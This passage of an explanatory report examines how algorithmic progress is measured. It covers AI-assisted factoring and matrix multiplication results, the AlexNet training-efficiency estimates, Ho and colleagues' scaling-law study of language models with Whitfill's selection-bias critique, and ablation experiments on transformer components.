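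None of this was algorithmic progress under Sherry and Thompson's definition. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* explains that Lu used a known method, the general number field sieve. AI coding agents helped Lu move existing open-source software onto GPUs and tune it. The main stage, sieving, collects billions of numerical relations that later stages use to work out the factors. Lu estimated that sieving was about ten times cheaper than with the best publicly known methods. The whole job used about 4,900 GPU-days and would have cost roughly $414,000 at market prices. A tenfold saving over six and a half years averages about 42% a year, but it combines better software with a change of hardware, so it doesn't settle the split between them that Grace found unclear.

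A record also depends on whether anyone tries to break it. The prizes for factoring RSA numbers ended in 2007, and Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor RSA-250, told Scientific American that RSA-260 should take only about three times as much computation as RSA-250 (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*). The years without a new record therefore understate how fast the feasible size was growing. AI agents greatly reduced the work of adapting the software, which probably helps explain why two records were set so close together.

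In November 2026, AI agents at Google DeepMind found an asymptotically better way to factor many numbers of the same length together. The method reduces the average computation for each additional 1024-bit number about thirtyfold compared with earlier methods, according to the Russian news report *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026).

### The end of the road for matrix multiplication

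A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the textbook way to multiply two N-by-N matrices takes about N³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Decades of further work brought it to about 2.371 by 2024, as *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) recounts. The exponent cannot go below 2, because the answer alone contains N² numbers. Many researchers hoped to reach that limit, and Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) describes "exponent two" as the field's aim.

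In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication can be brought arbitrarily close to 9/4 (2.25). On November 24 it published another, showing that no method can do better. Kasanmascheff outlines the second proof in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. It starts from networks that check a list for repeated items. If the exponent were below 9/4, mathematicians could compress many of these networks into one that is smaller than the known minimum for the task, which is a contradiction.

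For matrices with 1,000 rows, going from N³ to N^2.25 operations reduces the work by a factor of 178 in theory. Under Sherry and Thompson's formula, counting from 1940, this is an improvement of about 6% a year up to 2026, and the rate is zero from now on. A forecaster in 2025 who expected the exponent to reach 2 would have predicted a further 13-fold reduction at this size, but the true remaining reduction was 2.3-fold.

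Very little of the 178-fold saving is available in practice. The algorithms with record exponents have such large constant factors that they beat methods like Strassen's only for extremely large matrices, as Quanta Magazine (2022) explained. Reducing the constant factors could still make matrix multiplication faster in practice, even though the exponent can't fall further. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 when Strassen's method is applied twice.

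### What to expect in a single field

A smooth exponential is a poor default forecast of how a single algorithm will improve. Nearly half of the algorithm families in Sherry and Thompson's data hardly improved, and the rest typically improved in one or two large steps with long gaps between them. A trend fitted to such a history gives an average rate that may not match any actual year, and it doesn't show how close the algorithm is to its theoretical limit.

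Training efficiency is more like the chess programs and satisfiability solvers Grace studied. It depends on the network's design, the method of adjusting its parameters, the choice of data and the quality of the code, and researchers can improve each of these separately. If many improvements contribute, the total gain can grow fairly smoothly for years, although the rate may still drift or stall. But if one or two account for most of the gain, past progress will be more like that on the maximum subarray problem, where the average rate over the first five years would not have helped predict the sixth.

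## The compute needed to match AlexNet

AlexNet is a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained in 2012 to recognise what is in a photograph. It did so well on ImageNet, a test with 1.28 million labelled training images, that it set off a wave of interest in neural networks. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI made an early measurement of training efficiency in neural networks by working out how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet.

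The newest network in the measurement dates from 2019, and OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public list meant to track new records, has none after that. Later estimates mostly use either the measurement's method or a statistical alternative that appeared in 2022.

### Fixing the target

Hernandez and Brown trained a copy of AlexNet from public code. They scored it by top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct label is among the network's top five guesses. The copy reached 79.1%, which they used as the target, although the original paper reported 83.0%. They then trained 14 later networks, with little tuning, and noted when each one reached the target. The creators of EfficientNet, the fifteenth network, supplied its figures.

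The compute each network needed is

compute = operations per image × images per pass × passes needed to reach the target

AlexNet needed 90 passes through the images at 0.77 billion operations per image, while EfficientNet needed 4 passes at 0.39 billion. Both used the same number of images, so EfficientNet reduced the compute by a factor of (90/4) × (0.77/0.39), or 44.

| Record holder | Date | Passes | Saving from fewer passes | Saving per pass | Total saving |
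|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet | May 2019 | 4 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

The networks saved compute in different ways. GoogLeNet used over twice as much compute as AlexNet on each pass through the images, but needed far fewer passes. ShuffleNet needed more passes than GoogLeNet but used much less compute on each.

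A 44-fold reduction is about 5.46 halvings, so the compute requirement halved every 15.4 months on average over the 84 months from June 2012 to May 2019. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all six records gives a halving time of 15.8 months, and Hernandez and Brown report 16. At each of these rates, the requirement falls by a factor of about 1.7 per year.

For comparison, OpenAI's post *AI and Efficiency* takes Moore's law to mean that the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, which gives an 11-fold gain (2^3.5) over seven years. The gains from hardware and training efficiency multiply, so if hardware kept to that pace, training a network to AlexNet's level cost about 500 times less in 2019 than in 2012.

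The 44-fold saving is sensitive to choices that look minor. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes. If its creators had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold and the halving time about 17 months. Hernandez and Brown also changed the schedule for the learning rate, which controls how much each training step adjusts the parameters. Under the usual schedule, the rate dropped tenfold at the 31st pass, and many networks reached the target at exactly that pass. Hernandez and Brown smoothed out the drop for every network they trained except AlexNet, and this often raised the measured saving by a factor of two to four.

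The figure also covers only the final training run. EfficientNet came partly from an automated search through many possible designs, and the figure excludes the compute used for that search.

### A model fitted to published networks

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, dropped the single target. They took the published accuracy, compute and training data of roughly a hundred ImageNet networks and fitted one equation to all of them. Without its noise term, and with the fitted constants filled in, the equation is

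P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

P is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's first guess is correct. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. Compute and the number of images are expressed as multiples of AlexNet's, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. Its predicted accuracy is 0.709 × 0.856, or 61%, close to the actual 63%.

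Because the two fractions multiply, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy. With AlexNet's images and the methods of 2012, the data fraction is 0.856, so no amount of compute could bring the predicted accuracy above about 86%.

The halving time comes from the constants in C. A year of progress adds 0.159, which has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or 2.8. So

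halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 × 0.154/0.159 = 8.1

Erdil and Besiroglu then refitted the equation to many random resamplings of the data to see how much the estimate varied. The average halving time was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months. This is equivalent to the compute requirement falling by a factor of about 2.5 per year, with a range of 1.4 to 10. Over five years, halving every nine months would cut the requirement about 100-fold, and halving every 16 months about 13-fold.

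A hundred networks is a small sample for an equation with this many constants. Erdil and Besiroglu had to penalize large values, because otherwise about 5% of the resamplings gave unrealistic constants for the effect of data. They also assumed a constant rate of progress and cautioned that they could not tell from their data whether the rate had been constant.

### Dividing the credit

The equation can also be used to divide progress between algorithms, compute and data, but the share credited to compute depends on the order of the changes. Starting from AlexNet, ten times more compute adds 5.8 percentage points to the predicted accuracy. If five years of better methods come first, the same increase adds only 3.6 points.

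Erdil and Besiroglu handled this with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. In this two-factor example, compute's contribution is the average of 5.8 and 3.6, or 4.7 points. With three factors, there are six orders to average.

| Change | Better algorithms | More compute | More data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | no change in data |
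| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* attributes roughly 45% of overall progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. Algorithms mattered more in the early years, and compute and data mattered more later.

Most of the algorithmic share came from methods that made better use of compute, which explained four to eleven times as much of the improvement as methods that made better use of data. In the fitted equation, the yearly gain in the use of data (0.019) is too small to distinguish from zero.

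### Why the halving times differ

Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the gap partly to AlexNet's accuracy being an easy target. Early methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better methods save little compute. For a hard target, early methods might need an unlimited amount of compute, so almost all the progress is attributed to better methods.

Hernandez and Brown's own data show that an easy target can hide progress. VGG-11, a later and more accurate network, needed 38% more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy. ResNet-50 needed about twice as much as the older GoogLeNet, so it set no record either. It was larger than it needed to be for this target, and shrinking it cut the compute by a factor of 2.1.

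However, the low target can't explain the whole gap. Erdil and Besiroglu also used their model to calculate the halving time for five separate targets:

| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

They cite this table as evidence that the choice of target can change the halving time tenfold. It can, but nearly all of the change comes at the highest accuracy targets. At a target of 60%, slightly below AlexNet's accuracy, the halving time is still only half of what Hernandez and Brown measured. Hernandez and Brown also tried a harder target, ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy of 92.9%, and got a halving time of 17 months.

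Another difference is that Hernandez and Brown retrained old networks with modern code. They believed their copy of AlexNet started from better initial parameters than the original, which would lead them to underestimate progress. Erdil and Besiroglu add that retrained networks benefit from faster software libraries. This explanation seems weaker, because Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and a faster library mostly does the same operations in less time.

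Erdil and Besiroglu left out retrained copies for this reason. They also left out networks designed by automated search, including EfficientNet, the source of the 44-fold figure. This probably matters little, because without EfficientNet, Hernandez and Brown's records end at 25-fold in June 2018, which still gives a halving time of just under 16 months.

Most papers don't report training compute, so anyone using published results has to estimate it. For AlexNet, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* multiplied the peak speed of two GPUs by five and a half days of training and an assumed utilisation of 33% to get about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. OpenAI's list of records gives a little over half as much. Such errors largely cancel when one team counts every network's operations in the same way, but not when the estimates come from a hundred papers.

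Developers also choose how much compute to use, and their choice may depend on how good their methods are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works out the resulting bias. If teams with better methods also tend to train on a larger scale, the fitted equation counts some of the methods' effect as an effect of scale and underestimates progress. It overestimates progress if better methods allow teams to use smaller runs. Whitfill was writing about language models but argues that almost all estimates from observational data have this problem. Experiments can avoid it because the researcher sets both the compute and the method.

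The difference could also be mostly noise. Hernandez and Brown's rate is based on six records, and the interval around the nine-month estimate runs from under 4 months to over 25, so it includes 16 months.

### What later estimates kept

The "lines on a graph" approach, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls it, still uses a fixed target. The analyst picks a level of capability, finds the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and measures how quickly that compute falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) does this with recent language models. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly, also uses a fixed target, as do the experiments in which Gundlach and colleagues switched off one training technique at a time.

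Ho and colleagues applied the statistical approach to language models, replacing the accuracy equation with a scaling law. Epoch AI's forecasting tool, the *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, takes its baseline rate of efficiency growth, 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5-fold) a year, from the vision estimate. Tadepalli still drew on that estimate in October 2026, alongside language-model estimates, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

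Neither approach is clearly better. A fitted equation in effect averages over many targets, so researchers don't have to pick one, but it needs a lot of data and assumes a scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right (Anson Ho, *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, 2024).

Ho also points out that there are two ways to compare old and new methods, which could give different answers. Hernandez and Brown measured how much less compute new methods need to match old performance. The other way is to measure how much more compute old methods would need to match new performance. Hernandez and Brown expected the second number to be much larger when a network does something for the first time. They guessed that simply scaling up an earlier game-playing system to the level of AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute. Their 44-fold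 figure also excludes any gain from the invention of AlexNet itself.

The most serious weakness of both studies is that their main estimates rest on a single benchmark in a single domain. MLCommons' *AlgoPerf*, a later contest for training algorithms, reduces this problem by timing each entry on eight tasks, including speech recognition and reconstructing MRI scans. But it fixes the networks and the data, so it can't measure improvements in network design, which produced most of the gains on ImageNet.

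Hernandez and Brown's few comparisons in translation and two games suggest that the rate of efficiency improvement depends heavily on the domain. In English-to-French translation, the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, a halving time of six months. This rate is rough because it comes from only two networks. Still, a forecaster in 2020 would have predicted a 13-fold reduction in compute over five years from the ImageNet trend, but about a 1,000-fold reduction from the translation trend.

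## A scaling law with a time trend for language models

Erdil and Besiroglu had estimated progress in image networks by fitting one equation to many published results. In 2024 Ho and colleagues did the same for language models. They concluded that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months since 2012, a nearly threefold reduction each year. The study appeared as a preprint in March 2024 and as a conference paper in December 2024. Both versions give eight months as the main estimate, but most of the underlying numbers changed.

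### Old benchmarks and published scores

Comparing a model from 2012 with one from 2023 requires a test that researchers used in both years. Ho and colleagues chose Penn Treebank, which is mostly newspaper text, and WikiText-2 and WikiText-103, which are Wikipedia articles. Papers usually report scores on these as perplexity, which is e^L, where L is the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

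The team collected about 410 models from 226 papers and also tested 25 models itself. Only about 231 models had the publication date, parameter count and dataset size that the equation needs. Their training compute spans eight orders of magnitude. The main fit uses at most three models from each paper so that a few papers don't dominate the results.

The scores are only roughly comparable. When Ho and colleagues sorted the models by training data for the conference version, they found that about one in eight had trained on the test text. Models also differ in how much preceding text they use to predict a token. This context grew longer over the years, and the team roughly estimated that the resulting yearly reduction in loss was 10% to 60% of the reduction from algorithmic progress. The equation has no term for context length, so the time trend includes any such gain.

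### Effective parameters and effective data

The model starts from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and treats better methods as if they enlarged the network and the dataset. If Y is the publication date and Y₀ a reference date,

N_eff = N·e^(g_N(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D·e^(g_D(Y − Y₀))

N and D are the actual parameters and training tokens, and g_N and g_D are yearly growth rates. With g_D = 0.9, for example, a billion tokens are worth as much as 2.5 billion tokens were a year earlier. Putting these effective quantities into the scaling law gives

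L = E + (A/N^α)·e^(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β)·e^(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

where α_year = α·g_N and β_year = β·g_D. The size and text penalties now each shrink by a fixed percentage a year, even if N and D stay the same.

Ho and colleagues fitted A and B separately for each benchmark, since some texts are harder to predict than others, and used the same values of the other coefficients for all benchmarks. They set E, the loss that no model can remove, to zero because the data did not determine its value.

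| Coefficient | What it measures | March 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | how fast the size penalty falls as parameters increase | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| β | how fast the text penalty falls as tokens increase | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| α_year | yearly fall in the size penalty at fixed N | 0.004 | −0.001 |
| β_year | yearly fall in the text penalty at fixed D | 0.036 | 0.038 |

### From the coefficients to eight months

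The growth rates are ratios of these coefficients. With the March values,

g_N = 0.004/0.068 = 0.06 and g_D = 0.036/0.040 = 0.90

Training compute is about 6ND, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum, 0.96 a year. The compute needed for a fixed loss therefore falls by a factor of e^0.96, or 2.6, each year, and

halving time in months = 12·ln 2/0.96 = 8.7

The published figure is 8.4 months. It differs slightly because Ho and colleagues refitted the equation to 100 random resamplings of the data and reported the median halving time. The same arithmetic gives 6.6 months with the December coefficients, compared with a published median of 6.1 months.

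Nearly all the progress in this calculation comes from more efficient use of text, but the split between text and parameters is unreliable. In the resamplings, a high α_year tends to come with a low β_year, and neither is statistically significant on its own. Their sum is steadier and was positive in about 95% of resamplings. Ho later wrote in an Epoch AI newsletter that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the gain to parameters. The equation also doesn't separate better algorithms from better text, because either one lowers the loss for a given number of tokens.

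The definition of D is another weak point. Hoffmann and colleagues count every token a model sees in training, including repeats. Ho and colleagues count the size of the dataset, so 6ND covers only one pass even when a model makes several. Some of the papers report 100 to 1,000 passes. Counting all tokens seen would exaggerate the value of repeated text, so Ho and colleagues also tried a version in which each extra pass adds less.

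| Variation on the December fit | Median halving time | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main equation | 6.1 months | 3.3 to 11.3 (90%) |
| Add a floor E | 5.4 months | 2.4 to 10.8 (90%) |
| Adjust for vocabulary size | 5.5 months | 2.6 to 11.8 (90%) |
| Only models that trained on a benchmark's training text but not its test text | 5.7 months | 1.7 to 12.6 (90%) |
| Allow for correlation between models from one paper | 4.5 months | 1.5 to 9.9 (90%) |
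| Count all tokens seen | 3.0 months | 0.9 to 22.0 (95%) |
| Count tokens seen, with diminishing returns to repeats | 3.4 months | 0.9 to 10.9 (95%) |

The last two rows leave out models with an unknown number of passes. Assuming a single pass for those models and counting all tokens seen gives an interval consistent with no progress.

Ho and colleagues also tried the simpler fixed-target method, which gave halving times of 11.7 and 16.6 months for two performance levels in the December data. These estimates rely on only a few models, but they give reason to doubt that the true rate is as fast as most of the table's medians.

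### Choosing an equation by cross-validation

The main equation was one of 15 candidates. Some had separate rates or exponents for each benchmark, and some limited progress to parameters or to data. Ho and colleagues fitted each candidate with six strengths of a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero, giving 90 combinations.

They compared the combinations by leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes one language model from the data, fits the equation to the rest, predicts the missing model's loss, and repeats this for every model. Each combination's score is the average squared error of these predictions. They also tested a few extra equations for comparison, including one with no progress over time.

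| Equation | Lowest average squared error, December 2024 |
|---|---|
| No progress over time | 0.063 |
| Time trend, but only total compute instead of N and D | 0.055 |
| Main equation | 0.047 |
| Main equation plus exponents that change over time | 0.046 |
| Time trend, with separate exponents for transformers | 0.044 |
| Separate rate of progress for each benchmark | 0.042 |

Adding a time trend clearly helps. The main equation accounts for about 91% of the variation in the held-out results, but its squared error of 0.047 corresponds to a typical error of 0.22 in loss, or about 24% in perplexity. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so the typical error for a single model is about as large as the effect of two years of progress.

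They preferred the main equation to the one with the lowest error because it has fewer coefficients and gives a single rate. The main equation also beat the equations with varying exponents in the March data, but did slightly worse than them after the corrections for December. Varying exponents allow the gain to depend on scale, which the main equation rules out.

The compute-only equation gave halving times of one to five months. Ho and colleagues rejected it partly because it predicts the same loss for a one-parameter model trained on 10^24 tokens as for a trillion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, and that objection still holds. They also wrote that its predictions were far worse than any other candidate's. This was true in March, when its error was 0.72, but not in December.

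Cross-validation is an easier test than a hindcast. When it removes a model from 2018, it still fits the equation to the other models from 2018 and all later ones. It therefore tests how well the equation predicts models within a known period, so a low error is limited evidence that the equation can forecast the years after 2023.

### Why the published intervals differ

People quote ranges of 5 to 14 months, 2 to 22 months, and 1.5× to 64× a year for this study. The wider ranges mainly come from including more of the uncertainty about which equation is right.

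| Version | What the interval covers | Level | Halving time | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Main equation | 95% | 4.5 to 14.3 months | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| March | Ten best combinations of equation and penalty | 95% | 1.5 to 17.6 months | 1.6× to 256× |
| December | Main equation | 90% | 3.3 to 11.3 months | 2.1× to 12× |
| December | Main equation | 95% | 2.4 to 14.8 months | 1.8× to 32× |
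| December | 13 equations | 90% | 1.7 to 22.5 months | 1.4× to 133× |
| December | 13 equations | 95% | 0.9 to 24.6 months | 1.4× to about 10,000× |

The "5 to 14 months" in the March abstract comes from the main equation alone. For the December version, the team rechecked the data and fixed errors, which extended the fast end of the main equation's 95% interval.

The team also changed how it pooled the equations. The March version pooled the ten combinations of equation and penalty with the lowest errors. The published errors suggest that these came from only five equations, several counted more than once with different penalties. The December version includes each of 13 equations once, with its best penalty. The pooled median is 7.5 months, and the conference abstract by Ho and colleagues rounds the 90% interval to 2 to 22 months.

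The range of 1.5× to 64× is the same interval in different units, since 2^(12/22) is 1.5 and 2^(12/2) is 64. Without rounding, the upper end would be 133× instead of 64×. Ho's 2026 table in the Epoch AI newsletter labels it a 95% interval, but the conference abstract gives 90%. Ho and colleagues doubted the extremely fast rates and said they had included them for transparency.

Ho says that Parker Whitfill, whose criticism of the method appears below, also found an error in the study's code, but that the error made little difference to the numbers.

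### Checking the 22,000-fold total

Ho and colleagues also estimated that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 had improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. This is an extrapolation of the yearly rate. Nine years is 108 months, and at 7.5 months per halving that makes 14.4 halvings, so

2^14.4 ≈ 22,000

The equivalent yearly factor is 22,000^(1/9), or 3.04. This is consistent with the pooled median, but small changes in the halving time greatly change the total.

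| Halving time | Total saving over nine years |
|---|---|
| 5 months | 3.2 million-fold |
| 6.1 months (main equation, December) | 210,000-fold |
| 7.5 months (pooled median, December) | 22,000-fold |
| 8 months (headline) | 12,000-fold |
| 8.4 months (main equation, March) | 7,400-fold |
| 14 months | 210-fold |
| 22 months | 30-fold |

Nobody has directly observed a 22,000-fold saving in compute. The dataset contains no two models with the same performance and even a 10,000-fold difference in compute. Ho and colleagues point out that early researchers probably didn't train models large enough for such a comparison. They also caution that the figure doesn't mean a developer could use modern methods to shrink a large model by that factor, because some methods may give little or no benefit in small models. Later experiments tested the total saving by switching off individual techniques.

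### How much came from compute

Physical training compute grew even more over the same period. Ho and colleagues estimate that it grew about a million-fold, based on a doubling every six months, though that rate gives 260,000-fold in nine years and a million-fold in ten. With either figure, physical compute contributed 55% to 60% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, and algorithms contributed the rest.

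The team also used Shapley values to break down the improvement from one model to another for particular pairs of models. The recurrent networks in the table are an older design that reads text one token at a time, and the LSTM is an improved recurrent network.

| Change | More parameters | More text | More efficient use of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 17% | 40% | 44% |
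| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 50% | 26% | 24% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to Gopher | 55% | 24% | 22% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 57% | 38% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher | 62% | 25% | 13% |

More efficient use of parameters contributed almost nothing in these calculations. According to Epoch AI's summary of the study, larger models and datasets account for 60% to 95% of the gains and algorithms for 5% to 40%. The values in the conference paper's table are only illustrative, according to the paper. They use the coefficients' central estimates, and the split between N and D is the least stable part of the fit.

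Algorithms contributed less in the later pairs, probably because spending on compute rose so quickly. Ho and colleagues tested for a slowdown in algorithmic progress by allowing the rate to change once, trying each year from 2016 to 2020 as the breakpoint. The median rate was somewhat faster after every breakpoint, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. The test is too weak to detect a moderate change in either direction.

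The transformer also came out in 2017. In a version of the equation that multiplies both penalties by a constant for transformers, using the design was equivalent to having 9.6 times the compute at a scale of 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. That is about 23% of the 22,000-fold total on a logarithmic scale, or roughly two years of average progress. Switching to Hoffmann and colleagues' training rule was equivalent to having between 1.25 and 1.6 times the compute, depending on scale. In the March version, the estimate of this gain was up to fourfold.

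### What the trend assumes

In the equation, every developer has the same efficiency on a given date. It treats a university group and a leading company that published in the same month as having equally good methods, and any difference between them as noise. Whitfill challenges this assumption.

The time trend also multiplies effective parameters and data by the same factors at every model size, so a year of progress saves the same fraction of compute in a small training run as in a large one. The team's own results contradict this assumption. The transformer's estimated gain rises from 8.4 at 10^22 FLOP to 9.6 at 10^25, and the gain from the better training rule also grows with scale. If efficiency gains come partly from growth in compute, the fitted rate would overstate progress in a period when training runs stopped growing.

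Finally, the equation assumes that progress is exponential at a constant rate. The data are sparse before 2017, and one design, the transformer, may account for almost a quarter of the total progress. When Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to non-transformers alone, they could not establish from the data that there had been any progress. That smaller sample was very noisy, so the result doesn't show that methods stood still. But it remains unclear whether progress was steady or came partly in one large step, and the two would lead to different forecasts.

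### The selection-bias argument

Whitfill allows developers to differ by adding a term ε for the quality of a developer's methods compared with the average for that date. To keep the algebra simple, the argument assumes an unlimited number of parameters and no floor, so only the text penalty remains. In logarithms,

ln L = ln B − β·ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − β·ε

Researchers can observe L, D and Y but not ε, so they fit the equation without the last term. This omission is not a problem if ε is unrelated to the size of the dataset. But the two are probably related, because developers choose how much to train after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments.

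Let c be the covariance between ln D and ε, which is positive if developers with better methods use more text. Let s be the average yearly growth of ln D, and V the variance of ln D around that trend. In a large sample, the error in the estimated rate of progress, β_year/β, is

bias = −(β_year/β + s)·c/(V + c)

A positive c therefore makes the fit underestimate progress, and a negative c makes it overestimate progress. (The result requires V + c to be positive, which rules out only a very strong negative relation.)

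Either sign of c is plausible. A company that is good at collecting data may also be good at designing algorithms, which would make c positive. But a company with much better methods than its rivals may be able to lead the market with a modest dataset and see no reason to pay for a larger one.

To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill ran 1,000 simulations for each level of correlation between ln D and ε. Each simulation used the real dataset sizes and dates from the study and a true rate of progress of 0.45 a year.

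| Correlation | Estimated yearly rate | Halving time it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.165 | 50 months |
| none (the true rate) | 0.45 | 18 months |
| −0.5 | 0.93 | 9 months |

A true halving time of 18 months could produce an estimate close to the published one if developers with better methods tended to use smaller datasets. The size of this bias depends on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

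Whitfill also offers a rough estimate of the actual bias. Experiments that hold the method fixed give β of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. Since the rate is β_year/β, replacing 0.04 with 0.37 divides it by about nine. An eight-month halving time would become six years, and the compute needed would fall about 1.12-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold. Whitfill presents this only as a first pass, because the two values of β could differ for many reasons.

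One such reason is the missing floor. The experimental exponent of 0.37 applies only to loss above the floor E. With the refitted constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, doubling Chinchilla's training text cuts the text penalty by 23% but the total loss by only 0.9%. An equation without a floor describes the total loss, so its exponent must be much smaller. Ho and colleagues doubted that this explained the gap, because the exponents barely changed when they added a floor. But in that test the estimated floor for WikiText-103 was zero, so the equation for that benchmark hardly changed.

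Whitfill's algebra also shows that selection can't explain the whole gap. In this simplified model, the fit recovers β_year + β·s, the total yearly fall in ln L, and goes wrong only in dividing it between better methods and larger datasets. The simulation results imply that s is about 0.95, so datasets grew about 2.6-fold a year. If β were 0.37 instead of 0.04, larger datasets would account for an extra 0.33 × 0.95 = 0.31 of the yearly fall. Subtracting that from the estimated β_year of 0.036 leaves −0.28, which would mean methods were getting worse every year. The factor of nine is therefore a poor guide to the size of the bias, although a smaller bias in either direction is still quite possible.

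Ho's reply in the Epoch AI newsletter in February 2026 conceded that the assumption of equal developers was "clearly false" and called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho also accepted that estimates of this kind mostly assume away any dependence on scale, and that the 2024 study leaves out post-training.

Ho still thinks the compute requirement falls several-fold a year, partly because other methods also find fast progress, with newer estimates of 3× to 20× a year. This agreement supports his view less than it appears to, because nearly all of those estimates also use observational data and the same selection could bias them. Besides experiments, Whitfill suggests looking for data in which something unrelated to a developer's methods changed how much compute the developer used.

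Ho avoids part of the problem by comparing two OpenAI models that took roughly the same compute to train, GPT-3 and the 2025 model gpt-oss-20b. The newer model scores much higher on MMLU. Ho converts the difference into a gain of 2× to 5× a year, using the relation between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models. The estimate is based on only one pair of models and one benchmark, and part of the gain may come from training data better suited to exam questions.

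## Ablation experiments and gains that grow with scale

Ho and colleagues inferred their 22,000-fold compute saving from a fitted trend, which can't show which inventions were responsible. It should be possible to find the sources of such a saving by removing individual improvements from a modern model and measuring how much more compute it then needs. Gundlach and colleagues tried this. In small models they could account for less than a tenfold gain, and they traced most of the rest to two changes that save more compute as training runs get larger.

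### Taking a transformer apart

In an ablation experiment, researchers remove one improvement from a finished system and measure how much worse the system gets. Here, the measure is how many times as much training compute the system needs to reach the same loss. This factor is the improvement's compute-equivalent gain.

Gundlach and colleagues started with an up-to-date transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one component at a time for its predecessor, retuned the learning rate and trained the model again. They compared the versions at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

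| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising (rescaling) the numbers before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Adjusting parameters with AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm, a simpler way to normalise | 1.09× |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | under 1.05× |

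Studies of efficiency usually assume that gains from separate improvements multiply. To check this, the team built a "retro" transformer with older versions of the activation function, normalisation, word-order encoding and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured gain was 1.33×. When the comparison also included the switch from the older LSTM design to transformers, the predicted gain was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×.

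These measurements come from curves fitted to many runs. Individual training runs give 2.7× instead of 1.33×, and 5.9× instead of 7.9×, so even the small-scale results are rough. Both methods still give figures well below the products. The team argues that this is because the parts of a model suit each other, so an old part works less well in a modern model than it did in models of its own time, much as a Model T engine would in a modern car. Adding up separately published gains may therefore overestimate total progress.

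Some techniques are hard to test in tiny models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates for these from other papers. They allowed a gain of at most 2× for mixtures of experts and cited a study in which a poor tokeniser raised training costs by up to 68%. They put the total gain from all techniques at small scale below 100×, which is less than 1/220 of the 22,000× they were trying to explain.

### Two designs with different slopes

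An LSTM (long short-term memory network) carries forward a fixed-size memory as it processes text. A transformer can directly use all the earlier tokens when it predicts the next one, and it processes every position at once during training.

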